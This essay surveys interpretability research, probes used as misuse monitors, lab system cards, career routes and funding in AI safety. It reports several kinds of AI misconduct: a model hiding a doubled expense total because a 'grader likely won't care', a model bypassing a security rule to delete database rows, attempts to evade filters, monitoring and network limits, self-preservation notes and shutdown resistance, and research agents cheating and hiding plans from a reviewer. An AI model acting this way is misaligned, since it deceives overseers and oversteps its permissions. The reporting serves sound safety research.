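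SAEs did help the team in one way, by exposing a flaw in the training data. A feature that responded to question marks separated the harmful and harmless requests suspiciously well, and the researchers discovered that only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected such differences before the final test, so the SAEs contributed to the ordinary probe's score. However, Kantamneni and colleagues were able to find flaws of this kind with simpler methods.

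Several negative results, including its own and those of outside researchers, led Smith's team to suspect that the field had invested too much in SAEs. The team still thought SAEs were useful for exploring failures that nobody understands.

Marks thought the test was a poor way to judge SAEs, because even a perfect SAE might not produce a better detector. He argued that the test really measured whether detectors work better in new situations when they rely on only a few concepts, and he found the arguments for expecting this fairly weak. He would rather test whether people can use what they understand about a model. In his example, a classifier predicts someone's profession from a biography but relies partly on gender. A researcher reads the labels of the features it uses and switches off the ones about gender. She can do this without a set of examples that separates gender from profession,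 which she would need to train a better classifier in the usual way.

Marks thinks most of the value of interpretability lies in cases like this, where nobody has the data to train a probe for the problem. He attributes only about 35% of the value to discovering problems that nobody expected. But he admits that deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well, so his example was easier than it had seemed. A commenter doubted that such cases would be common, since researchers could put their interpretability effort into making the missing data instead. Before starting a project, a newcomer would benefit from working out whether she could build the data set in less time than it would take to understand the model.

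### What the 99.9% figure means

Wiblin asked Nanda about the probe, describing it as detecting harmful intentions in an AI 99.9% of the time. Nanda replied that this was technically true but people would probably be more impressed than they should be. The probe detects when the user wants something harmful. Many people hope interpretability will reveal whether the model itself intends harm, which this probe doesn't detect.

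Like the detection scores in the Stanford benchmark, the figure measures only how often the probe ranks a harmful request above a harmless one. It is easy to mistake for the share of harmful requests that the probe catches. To use the probe as an alarm, a company has to choose a threshold, and because harmful requests are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can mean that most of the requests it flags are harmless.

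Suppose the scores of harmful and harmless requests form two bell curves of equal width, and the company sets the threshold so that the probe wrongly flags one harmless request in 1,000. With an AUROC of 0.999, the probe would then catch about 90% of harmful requests. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a million requests include 100 harmful ones. The probe would catch about 90 of these and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 12 would be real.

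A company could hardly ban users on that basis, but it could send the flagged requests to a slower, more accurate check, which would have to examine about 1,100 requests instead of a million.

### Probes as monitors

This kind of first filter has to be cheap because it runs on everything. Nanda pointed out that if monitoring doubled the cost of running Gemini, it would double what Google has to spend. A probe adds almost nothing to that cost. For each token, a simple probe on Gemma 2 9B multiplies each of 3,584 activations by a weight and adds up the results, which takes about 7,000 operations, compared with about 18 billion for the model.

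Google now uses probes to catch misuse in public versions of Gemini, which is probably the most practical use of model internals for safety so far. In January 2026, Google DeepMind researchers reported that probes that worked on short prompts often failed on very long ones. Their work on this problem informed the probes used in Gemini.

People outside the companies cannot easily judge how well such probes work against determined attackers. Nanda warned in 2025 that people had spent years trying to get around models' refusals but had had little chance to attack probes. A company that published every successful attack would help future attackers, so good public data may never exist.

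How much credit interpretability deserves is also debatable, because it depends on whether probes count. Marks doesn't count a probe as interpretability if people use it only to sort requests and learn nothing from the direction it finds. By his definition, interpretability lost to an ordinary statistical method in the Google DeepMind test. By the broad definition, the probe that won was a simple interpretability method that beat a complicated one. Someone who wants to build monitors can ignore this dispute, but she will need skill in data and statistics more than in tracing circuits.

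### Could anyone name a success in 2025?

In August 2025, Christopher Potts of Stanford wrote in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that he still had no success story to point to in safety. He is enthusiastic about the field and listed several ways it had improved AI models, but he thought most safety gains had come from tests of behaviour, adjustments to training and well-designed software.

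Potts's example was GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that began flattering its users to an extreme degree in 2025. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour. OpenAI traced the causes by informal analysis, then fixed them by changing the later stages of training and the model's standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody found a circuit for flattery or got a warning from reading the model's activations. Potts said he would have been convinced if advanced interpretability had played a meaningful part.

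Elsewhere in the same essay, he is less strict and counts informal analysis of how networks learn and behave as interpretability. By that standard, the investigation of GPT-4o might qualify. His doubt is therefore about methods for reading a model's internals. The best place to look for a change since 2025 is system cards, the reports that labs publish about a new model's abilities and safety tests.

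### What Anthropic found before release

Anthropic has published the most about this. Its *Claude Opus 4.6 system card*, from early 2026, describes the use of SAE features, circuit tracing and activation oracles as an experiment with "practical tools for investigating model behavior". Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Anthropic also repeated several safety tests while suppressing Opus 4.6's internal representations of being tested, as it had done with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

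For Claude Mythos Preview, the company used SAE features to search through transcripts from training. According to *Section 4b*, an online summary of part of the model's system card, researchers chose features for concepts such as deception, distress and cheating to get a reward. An automated system sampled transcripts, picked out those where a feature's activity was in its top 1%, grouped them and filtered out the harmless ones. One of the remaining episodes involved a feature for strategic manipulation.

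This is a good way to decide which transcripts to read first. But some transcripts will always rank in the top 1%, even if the model behaves perfectly, so the finding depends on how people or other AI systems judge them afterwards.

The fullest example is in Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. The company gave a Claude-based investigator a natural language autoencoder, which translates activations into ordinary text. The investigator looked for places where this text contradicted the model's written reasoning or included things the model had not written. Claude then grouped the findings, and people reviewed them.

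In one case, a model checking expenses noticed that one receipt had broken several overlapping rules. Adding up both charges would count the same receipt twice. The model wrote that it would include both and mention the overlap, but its final report gave the doubled total without mentioning it. As the model wrote its reasoning, its translated activations included "maybe the grader is lenient" and "the grader likely won't care", although nobody had told it about a grader.

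In another case, the model tried to delete rows from a company's live database, and a security rule blocked it. It considered handing the job back to the user but used a workaround instead. Just before that, the translated activations suggested that it mistakenly believed the user had approved. When the model wrote notes for its own later sessions, self-preservation came up in the translations, but in a detached, descriptive way that Anthropic didn't consider worrying.

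If the translations are right, the database case shows that interpretability can help distinguish two faults that can look the same from outside but need different remedies. In the first, the model mistakenly represents an action as permitted and needs to get better at keeping track of what the user has said. The second is more serious, because the model takes an action despite representing it as forbidden. Anthropic found signs of this fault as well, since the translations sometimes described an action as destructive or out of bounds while the model was taking it.

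The evidence is still weak in several ways. Anthropic ran the system largely on an early version of Opus 5, so the findings may not hold for the released version. The translations can describe things that aren't in the activations. Claude also did much of the investigating. *Construct Validity of Claude Opus 4.8's System Card*, which discusses an earlier model, argued that when evaluators come from the same family as the model, their agreement may only reflect shared assumptions.

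More importantly, the investigator mostly read transcripts that behavioural monitors had already flagged, so it could explain suspicious behaviour but had little chance of finding a problem in a transcript that looked innocent. Ordinary monitoring of the model's use inside Anthropic also caught the most serious conduct in the report, rare attempts to get around safety filters and network restrictions. To check whether Opus 5 was deliberately doing badly in tests of dangerous abilities, Anthropic relied on transcripts and didn't look inside the model. Anthropic's account of what the activations revealed mentions no resulting change to Opus 5.

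Interpretability therefore partly meets Potts's standard. Researchers now regularly use it to investigate real models, and the experiments on test recognition have changed how much trust those models' good test results deserve. A sceptic could still ask for one example of a dangerous fault that a company found by reading activations, would otherwise have missed, and fixed before release.

### What OpenAI and Google have reported

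There is less evidence from OpenAI. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes tests of behaviour, attempts by testers to break the model's safeguards, and monitors that read the model's actions and written reasoning. It credits none of its findings to methods that read activations. The commentary *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* says that OpenAI has no other white-box methods in use to fall back on, though it is investing in several alternatives.

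Google DeepMind's *Model cards* includes one for Gemini 4 Argon, but the company describes these cards as "simple, structured overviews". The interpretability team's publications better show what the team has achieved. Its best-known investigation, into Gemini's resistance to shutdown, needed only prompts and the model's written reasoning.

These reports are an imperfect measure, because a lab may use interpretability without mentioning it, or mention it to make its testing sound thorough. Anthropic also has a research programme and investments that benefit if interpretability has a good reputation, so its longer reports don't prove that its methods catch more problems than its competitors' do.

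### When written reasoning becomes less reliable

Labs have managed without interpretability partly because they could read the reasoning their models wrote before acting, but this is becoming less reliable. OpenAI found that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers told Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded.

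OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text. It also found that Astra breaks safety rules less often than its predecessor when nobody tells it to evade monitoring. But the company took the trend seriously and concluded that it needs ways to audit a model that don't depend on its chain of thought.

A method that reads activations becomes more valuable when a model reveals less in its reasoning, even if the method doesn't improve. As an invented example, suppose a model makes 100 attempts at misconduct and people catch 90 of them by reading its reasoning. A method that catches half of the rest would catch five more. If the model revealed less and people caught only 60, the same method would catch 20 more.

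Several safety experts told Fortune (*Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture*, 2026) that they worried less about Astra itself than about other developers copying and extending its design until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning readable. If that work succeeds, written reasoning will stay useful for longer and reading activations will be less urgent.

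The UK's AI Security Institute gives a related reason to look inside models. It tested Opus 5 before release and found that the model rarely mentioned being tested. But when asked directly to tell one of the institute's main tests from real use, the model was right 95% of the time. The institute said it couldn't be confident that the good behaviour it saw in tests would continue in real use, because models may be able to act on the knowledge that they are being tested without writing it down.

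Methods for reading activations may still not work when people need them. Researchers often check what they find inside a model against its written reasoning, and they lose that check as the reasoning becomes less informative. A new design may also make activations harder to interpret. Better tests of behaviour and tighter limits on what a model can do would help too, so less informative reasoning strengthens the case for those fields as well as for interpretability.

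### Who achieved what

The labs produced most of the results that directly concern frontier models. Marks's contest, the translations of Opus 5's activations and the probes in Gemini all required models or data that outsiders don't have. For the same reason, if interpretability ever stops a dangerous release, someone at the lab or an embedded evaluator will have found the problem.

Outsiders contributed more to the methods, including the early probing studies and the tests that exposed the weaknesses of SAEs. Smith's team cites another such test, by Apollo Research, in which ordinary probes detected deceptive behaviour better than SAE probes did.

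Researchers also carry knowledge between outside groups and AI labs. Subhash Kantamneni, who helped lead the critical study of SAE probes at MIT, co-wrote Anthropic's paper on natural language autoencoders. An outsider's effect on safety is therefore easy to underestimate, because the result may appear years later in a lab's report. It is also easy to exaggerate, because labs have their own reasons to develop simple methods and might have developed them without outside help.

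### Is Amodei's goal for 2027 near?

In April 2025, Amodei wrote that Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. That goal is more modest than his "MRI for AI", which he expected to take five to ten years. As of late 2026, the 2027 goal doesn't look close.

Anthropic has moved fast. In early 2025, its researchers were looking for one planted goal in an experimental model. By July 2026, they were using an automated investigator to read the activations of a commercial model, Opus 5, at scale, and it reported several kinds of misconduct. These findings show that the method can detect some of the model's problems. But nobody knows how many problems Opus 5 had in total, so the findings can't show whether the method detects most of them.

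Auditing games are the obvious way to measure how often a method finds a model's problems, because the organisers know what they planted. The games would need many more models than the 2025 contest had. If investigators found the problem in nine models out of ten, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to almost 100%, which would barely support the claim that the method finds most problems. The organisers would also have to include models with nothing wrong, to see how often the method raises a false alarm. Even then, planted problems might be easier to find than those that arise by accident.

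Current methods also work least well on the models that labs now most need to check. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* warned in December 2025 that most methods struggle with large models that act in complicated environments and reason at length. Nanda had already published an article in May 2025 called "Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI". He told 80,000 Hours that he doesn't expect any other field to find deceptive AI reliably either, and that detecting it with medium reliability would still be incredibly helpful.

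Marks suggests a fairer test for now, which is whether today's crude methods are already useful. He reasons that they should be if interpretability is ever going to be useful, because he doubts that complete and exact knowledge of a model would be much more valuable than a vague, approximate picture. These methods have been useful in investigations and, if probes count as interpretability, for monitoring. The methods with the best practical record so far are also among the simplest, and a newcomer can learn to use them in weeks.

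## How newcomers get in, publish and find work

Interpretability is one of the easiest safety fields to start in, but a beginner who makes quick progress may still struggle to find a permanent job. Safety organisations have plenty of promising applicants and too few senior researchers to supervise them. AI agents can also do a growing share of junior researchers' work.

### The first few weeks

A beginner in interpretability soon finds out whether an idea works. In a free notebook, she can compute a refusal direction from 20 harmful and 20 harmless requests, steer a small open-weight model with it, and see within minutes whether the model now refuses a harmless request, such as one for a pancake recipe. If it doesn't, she can try another layer.

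Newcomers need little mathematical theory to start. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he meets mathematically minded people who think they must take a maths degree before they can work on safety. He has mostly used linear algebra, probability, and the basics of information theory and multivariable calculus. He thinks it matters more to understand what a matrix equation means than to know many theorems. He advises beginners to do many tiny projects. If they find after two weeks that one was a bad idea, they have learned something about choosing projects.

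Evaluations, which test what a model can or will do, are about as easy to start. A beginner writes a set of questions or a scenario, runs a model through it and counts how often the model misbehaves. She doesn't need access to the model's internals, so she can test the newest closed models and pay for each use. At an invented price of $10 per million tokens, 1,000 runs of 2,000 tokens each would cost $20. ARENA's course has a chapter on evaluations, and free software such as Inspect handles much of the routine work. It is much harder to show that a test measures what it is supposed to.

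In scalable oversight, each answer takes longer to get. One standard experiment imitates people supervising an AI system that knows more than they do. The researcher trains a strong model on a weak model's answers, then checks how much of the strong model's ability comes through:

share recovered = (strong model taught by the weak one − weak model) ÷ (strong model taught with correct answers − weak model)

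Suppose the weak model gets 60% of the questions right, and the strong model gets 75% after learning from the weak one and 90% after learning from correct answers. Learning from the weak model then closes half the gap between 60% and 90%. The beginner has to train three models to measure this. Other experiments in the field need people to judge arguments between AI systems, and she has to recruit and pay them.

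A researcher who builds a model organism trains a model to misbehave and then tests whether it does. If the test finds no misbehaviour, she has to work out whether the training failed or the test missed it. Half an hour of training can be enough to change a small model's behaviour, and it costs $2 on a GPU that rents for $4 an hour.

### Applying to a training programme

Most newcomers need an experienced supervisor before they can do publishable research, and they usually find one through a training programme. In summer 2026, MATS paired 120 fellows with 100 mentors for 10 to 12 weeks. Fellows meet their mentor for at least an hour a week. For the programme that begins in January 2027, MATS offers a $19,200 stipend, free housing and $24,000 for computing, enough to rent a $4-an-hour GPU for 6,000 hours. Fellows therefore have little need to choose a field based on how much its research costs.

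The most detailed figures on who gets in come from unsigned analyses that appear to use MATS's own records. According to *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 2,203 people applied for summer 2026, 804 reached the final stage and 126 (5.7% of applicants) received offers. In the final stage, applicants apply to individual research groups, which MATS calls streams, and each stream ranks the people it would like to take. About two-thirds of those ranked by at least one stream received an offer.

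*Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* breaks the final stage down by field. The table combines its counts with the comparison of first projects.

| Field | Main teaching material | A cheap first project | MATS streams | Finalists ranked by a stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | ARENA, literature reviews, free notebooks | Find a refusal direction and steer with it: free | 8 | 41 of 604 (6.8%) |
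| Evaluations of dangerous capabilities | ARENA, Inspect, public benchmarks | Repeat a published test on a newer model: about $20 | 11 | 60 of 699 (8.6%) |
| Scalable oversight | Papers and their code | Train a strong model on a weak one's answers: about $6 | 13, including control | 59 of 627 (9.4%) |
| Model organisms | Papers and their code | Plant a bad habit in a small model: about $2 a run | No separate count | No separate count |

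Interpretability had the lowest success rate, but the differences are small and could be due to chance. The count also leaves out Nanda's stream, which selects its fellows separately. He has supervised about 60 people through MATS, so leaving him out makes interpretability look more competitive than it is. Some applicants he doesn't select get another chance, because his colleague Arthur Conmy also interviews people from Nanda's selection sprint.

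Finalists also don't have to commit to one field. The three groups of streams had 1,930 applicants between them, but only 804 people reached this stage, so the average finalist applied in at least 2.4 of the three fields. Someone who can't decide between interpretability and control can apply for both and see which accepts her.

A rejection is only limited evidence of how well an applicant would do. *MATS fellow selection* (2026) compares earlier fellows' applications with the ratings their mentors later gave them. The applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in ratings, depending on the cohort. A coding test predicted who got in but not how well they did afterwards, probably in part because few people with low scores got in, which left little variation to study. MATS encourages people to reapply and says it routinely accepts candidates who have tried many times.

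### Many juniors, few supervisors

A fellowship lasts a few months, or up to about 15 with an extension, and most fellows then need a job. At the end of 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who said that many talented juniors were entering the field but there were too few senior people to supervise them. More money doesn't solve this quickly, because a senior researcher who takes on too many juniors supervises all of them badly. Organisations therefore prefer people who can work without much guidance, most of whom already have experience.

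MATS can find mentors for its fellows because mentoring takes a few hours a week for one season, whereas an employer has to supervise a new researcher for years. The gap between the number of fellows and the number of jobs could widen, since MATS now runs three programmes a year. If each took 120 people, 360 would finish every year, while the 2025 count of safety organisations found only about 600 technical staff in the entire field.

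Employers who need to avoid a bad hire rely heavily on references. MATS's interviewees said they learned more from having worked with a candidate, or from a trusted colleague who had, than from qualifications, interviews or even publications. General academic references helped them little, because "every professor says their students are brilliant". A beginner's choice of supervisor may therefore matter more for her prospects than her choice of field. If a respected control researcher offers to supervise her and nobody in interpretability does, she has a good reason to choose control.

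Some interviewees said even a three-month fellowship is too short to show an employer whether someone can work independently or does well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials instead, which would produce less research but let them try out four or five times as many candidates.

Frontier labs also have two kinds of safety job. Research staff test new ideas, and small interpretability projects prepare people for this work. They don't prepare people for implementation jobs, which involve building safety measures into products without making the models worse at coding or following instructions. Those jobs require the skills of a senior software engineer, and labs fill most of them from their own engineering staff.

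Interpretability has a fairly wide range of employers, though that doesn't guarantee a junior vacancy at any of them. In 2025 Nanda recommended the teams at Anthropic and OpenAI, the start-up Goodfire, the nonprofit Transluce, and university groups such as David Bau's at Northeastern and Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas's at Harvard. He added, jokingly, that his own team at Google DeepMind might be hiring in 2026.

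### Getting a paper accepted

Nanda told 80,000 Hours that weekly supervision is often enough for someone new to interpretability to get a paper into a top conference in three or four months. His fellows were chosen through a demanding selection process, so most beginners will probably take longer. The fastest route in other fields may not be much slower. MATS has a large joint stream that covers control, scalable oversight, model organisms and models' internals, and its fellows usually become first or joint first author of a paper. Many need further funding after the programme to finish their papers.

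The available success rates don't separate interpretability from other fields. MATS found that 75% of the fellows who stayed on after one 2024 programme had published their results in some form, including blog posts and code. Of those, 57% had work accepted by a conference, or about 43% of the whole group. In a 2025 survey of MATS alumni, about three-quarters of the 73 respondents from cohorts before the latest had published something since the programme, and 40% had a paper at a top conference. Successful alumni were probably more likely to answer, so the true shares may be lower.

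Newcomers still seem able to publish interpretability research in academic venues, despite the resistance to it that Amodei saw in parts of academia in 2025. Nanda was organising a mechanistic interpretability workshop for December 2025 at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences. The next workshop, in 2026, had more than twice as many submissions, so competition from other interpretability papers is now probably a bigger obstacle than academic resistance.

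Luck also affects which papers get accepted. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) cites two experiments in which NeurIPS gave the same papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a different committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. If a paper has an even chance at each conference, it has an 87.5% chance of getting into at least one of three (1 − 0.5³). But three attempts can take more than a year, and a junior researcher on a short grant may run out of money first.

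### Is publishable work what safety needs?

NeurIPS reviewers assess a paper's quality, clarity, significance and originality. Useful safety research can score badly on originality. Google DeepMind's investigation of shutdown resistance, for instance, challenged an alarming interpretation of a model's behaviour but introduced no new technique.

Researchers could publish one sparse autoencoder (SAE) after another by improving on an agreed metric, whether or not the new SAE was more useful. A newcomer who chooses a project based on what reviewers will accept can easily end up in the most crowded part of the field.

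Usefulness and originality don't always conflict. The outside tests of SAEs were useful partly because they came with new benchmarks, datasets or proofs, which also made them more original. Someone checking a lab's lie detector could likewise publish the difficult cases she builds, and other researchers could then test the next detector on them.

A new safety researcher has less reason to focus on publishing than a future professor does, since safety employers put more weight on references. A supervisor who has watched her do a careful replication can vouch for her judgement even if no conference accepts the paper. One good paper still helps, and in the analysis of MATS selection, a candidate's publication record was the most consistent predictor of later ratings.

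### Which skills carry over?

Nanda thinks people struggling to get into any safety field might benefit from learning some interpretability, because they can pick up technical skills without a team or much computing power. They learn to run and change models, design controlled experiments and look for other explanations of a result. Researchers also need these skills for work on evaluations and model organisms.

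Other fields require more. Applicants to one MATS stream in control should have solid Python skills and ideally some earlier research or experience with Inspect and ControlArena, a tool for testing control methods. The Alignment Research Center, which works on a mathematical approach to explaining networks, looks for people with a strong maths background. A mentor in agent foundations, the theoretical study of when people could justifiably trust an AI system, says an applicant's fit is roughly proportional to their philosophical skill times their mathematical skill.

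Interpretability is poor preparation for AI policy. MATS's interviewees said many technically strong candidates didn't know how government institutions work, which agencies exist or how officials make policy. People learn much of this only by working in government. Policy work also requires them to explain technical matters to non-specialists and accept partial victories, and an interpretability project gives them little practice at either.

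The skills also lead to ordinary machine learning jobs, so a training grant may end up paying for the development of more capable AI. Few early MATS alumni seem to have gone that way. In 2024, MATS listed three from its earlier cohorts who said they were working on AI capabilities. Two worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, and one of them described the job as alignment work too. The third worked at an incubator for start-ups meant to improve safety. Alumni who had left safety may have been less likely to report their jobs.

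### Where fellows end up

MATS says 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency or security. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* looked at more than 600 current and former fellows of nine programmes, including MATS, and found about 80% of alumni still in AI safety. That figure is rough because the project had no formal definition of working in safety. More than 10% of the fellows had gone on to another fellowship, possibly because they needed more training or couldn't find a job.

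Some people who work in safety have no employer. Of the fellows who stayed on for the 2024 extension, 61% were working full time on safety within five months of finishing it. But only 6% of the group were at technical safety organisations, while 33% were doing independent research, 22% were pursuing a doctorate and 17% had not found employment. Independent researchers need grants, so some of these fellows had only postponed the problem of finding a job.

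None of these figures separates people who did interpretability from the rest. They also describe people chosen by a selective programme, and almost nothing is known about the roughly 2,000 applicants MATS turned down for summer 2026. The 75% figure is therefore not a reliable guide to whether someone without an offer will have a career in safety. A better early sign is whether an experienced researcher wants to keep working with them after a first project.

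### Agents that beat researchers' first ideas

Junior researchers often take a known problem, try variations on published methods and see which scores best. AI agents can already do this well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents ten faults to reduce in small open-weight models, including deception, flattery of users and giving in to jailbreaks. For each fault, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, wrote a short paper on it and trained the model for about half an hour. A separate program scored the result, and the agents could read each other's findings before their next attempt.

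The score measures how much of the gap between the original model and perfect behaviour a method closes:

share closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (1 − original score)

A method that raises a model's score on a benchmark from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap to 1.0. The researchers used three to five benchmarks for each fault and took the geometric mean of the shares closed, so a method that left any benchmark score unchanged got zero overall. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

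For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety proposed methods for seven of the ten faults. Each had written a paper on at least one of the ten and could spend up to eight hours on an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*.

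An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. Running five agents for 6.4 hours cost about $130, plus perhaps as much again for GPUs. One idea from a human researcher could cost $1,200 before anyone had tested it.

The comparison was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the human researchers couldn't see how their idea scored and then improve it. The agents also had more chances of a lucky score, with about 150 scored attempts at each fault compared with about four human ideas. But luck can't explain the largest gap, which was 65 points on deception. If all the methods were equally good and random error typically moved a score by three points, the best of 150 would beat the best of four by only about five points.

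The agents didn't seem to need experienced researchers to suggest ideas either. In 30 runs that started from a human idea, they did about as well as in 30 runs where they chose their own. But they relied on earlier human research. Their methods against jailbreaks, for example, edited the refusal direction that Andy Arditi and colleagues had found when Arditi was a trainee.

The agents also needed monitoring, as Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance, and in some it tried to hide a forbidden plan from the program that reviewed its code. None of the methods the researchers reported as best came from cheating.

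Scalable oversight faces this competition too. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents work on training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision, and report that the agents did better than human researchers. Both projects came at least partly from Anthropic's fellowship programme, so people on a training route helped build systems that may replace some junior work.

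### Agents that couldn't write a good paper

Agents did much worse at research without a score to improve. Kirgis and colleagues took the questions behind two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and gave each to an agent, again based on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents had six days, $3,000 for model fees and extra money for GPUs. The researchers who wrote the submissions had spent months on the same questions, and they reviewed the agents' results as they would a conference paper.

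They rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had done all the engineering, including repairing broken GPU set-ups and running hundreds of experiments, but they made poor decisions about what to do next. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and each spent less than half of its model budget.

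One of the questions resembles interpretability research. The agent had to find a way for a model for tabular data to detect when new data differs from the data it was built on. It designed six measures, some based on the model's internals, and concluded from their failure that the internals offered no advantage. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this conclusion "a huge leap". An AI reviewer that the agent consulted had raised the same objection. The agents usually responded to such criticism by adding caveats instead of running better experiments.

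Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them. One project went wrong in much the same ways when repeated with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software. But Kirgis and colleagues plan to test stronger models, and these results could soon be out of date. Before the experiment, most of the team's own forecasters expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors, but the agents didn't.

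### What a junior's work is worth now

These experiments suggest that a beginner should avoid projects where success means a higher score on an existing benchmark. In interpretability, that includes training a slightly better probe or SAE. Agents can try 150 versions in the time a beginner takes to try a few, and more agents can be added quickly.

Chen and colleagues' agents could only work on faults that people already knew how to measure. When a model misbehaves in a new way, someone has to notice it, work out what is happening and build a reliable test. The need for this work favours newcomers in evaluations, who learn to build such tests, and those in interpretability who investigate strange behaviour in real models. It does little for newcomers who only want to improve standard tools.

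The organisations that MATS interviewed expect that within two to five years they will need fewer juniors for routine technical work and more people with research taste, the ability to pick promising questions and drop bad ones. Kirgis's agents had little research taste, but most beginners also have little. A senior researcher with a few hours to spare might therefore get more done by directing agents than by training a junior.

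The argument for training the junior anyway is that the field is short of senior researchers and she may become one. If that takes her three years, her value depends heavily on how good AI systems are by then. Funders should pay for fewer beginners in every safety field if they expect agents to have excellent research judgement in two years, and for more if they expect that judgement to improve slowly, but only where the beginners will have good supervisors.

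A beginner can also use agents to develop her judgement faster. MATS's interviewees said that juniors often accept badly designed AI-written code that experienced engineers would notice, and somebody has to rewrite it later. She could have an agent replicate an interpretability paper, which might take a day, and spend the rest of the week looking for the agent's mistakes.

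## What a grant for outside interpretability buys

A funder can change the supply of supervisors, computing power and model access, which a newcomer largely cannot. If interpretability has too few supervisors for its applicants, a funder can pay an experienced researcher to start a group, but a newcomer can only look elsewhere. A foundation can therefore reasonably fund interpretability while advising most newcomers to choose another field.

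### What the main funders have offered

Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, expected to spend about $40 million on technical safety research over five months, according to its *Request for Proposals* (2025). Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million. The request listed 21 research areas, seven of them under "model transparency", including probes for monitoring, benchmarks for interpretability methods and small models that are easier to study.

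Open Philanthropy didn't say how it would divide the money between areas. An equal split would have given those seven about $13 million, but this probably overstates the foundation's enthusiasm. Only one of the eight areas it marked as favourites, using white-box methods for practical tasks, came from the transparency group. The foundation said that such applications had been limited so far, and that researchers had found few cases where interpretability beat black-box methods.

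Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), a guide for applicants, required anyone applying white-box methods to a practical task to compare them with the strongest black-box methods. Anyone proposing a new way to find features had to name the weakness of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that it would address. The foundation also preferred substantially new methods to small changes that raise an established score.

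Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, ran a smaller programme in 2026 entirely for interpretability. It offered between $300,000 and $1 million for projects of one to three years on detecting and correcting deception by language models. Applicants could ask for time on Schmidt Sciences' GPUs instead of money to rent GPUs elsewhere. The programme sought methods that outperform baselines that lack access to a model's parameters, and it excluded research on SAEs that doesn't test whether they improve monitoring or steering. Schmidt Sciences calls the programme a pilot and says good results may lead to a much larger investment.

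The UK government's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a fund backed by governments, companies and philanthropists. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the fund has £27 million and received more than 800 applications, of which it shortlisted 101 and funded 60. That works out at about £450,000 per project. Interpretability was one of many eligible subjects. The fund's call for interpretability research included questions such as whether lie detectors become less effective when developers train models against them, and whether today's methods would still work on models that reason without writing anything down.

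The institute did not announce a separate total for interpretability. It described three of the 60 projects in detail, and only one is close to the field. That project is an attempt by the nonprofit LawZero to build an AI system whose reasoning people can inspect. The other two are about the economics of incentives and a more predictable way to train models. Future applicants can't count on another round soon, because the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* now calls a similar programme in 2026 unlikely.

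The US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced $9 million for the National Deep Inference Fabric, a shared service that lets outsiders experiment on the internals of large open-weight models. HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models* shows that NSF had committed $6.2 million of this by August 2025 and that the award runs until April 2028. David Bau, who leads the service, had earlier received philanthropic money. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) lists $16.6 million for several kinds of alignment research, and Bau was one of the interpretability researchers who shared in it.

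Frontier labs pay outsiders too. Anthropic gives its fellows $3,850 a week and about $15,000 a month for computing. Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* puts the stipend at a little over $65,000 for the four-month programme, so each fellow costs about $125,000 with computing. More than 200 people have taken part since early 2025, according to Anthropic. At current rates, 200 fellowships would cost about $25 million, though the programme covers control, scalable oversight and other subjects as well as interpretability.

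### Four ways to spend $1.5 million

The table compares four ways a foundation could spend $1.5 million on outside interpretability. It uses real grants and stipends where possible and assumes, as before, that a GPU with 141 GB of memory costs $4 an hour. It leaves out overhead, the part of a grant that a university or nonprofit keeps for administration and buildings. Schmidt Sciences caps overhead at 10%.

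| Use | What the money buys | Limit it removes | Limit that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salaries for newcomers | 12 four-month fellowships on Anthropic's terms | Living costs and computing | Too few supervisors, and too few jobs afterwards |
| Senior researchers who supervise | Two small groups for two years | Too little supervision | Too few people able to lead a group |
| Shared computing | 250,000 GPU-hours and $500,000 for engineers | Too little memory for the largest open-weight models | No access to closed models |
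| Paid replication | Five thorough checks of labs' claims | Too little reward for checking | No access to closed models |

Newcomers can cost less than this. The next MATS programme offers each fellow $43,200 for living costs and computing, so $1.5 million would cover at most 34 places, before housing and staff. But more places help only if someone can supervise the people who fill them. Suppose one supervisor can look after four juniors properly:

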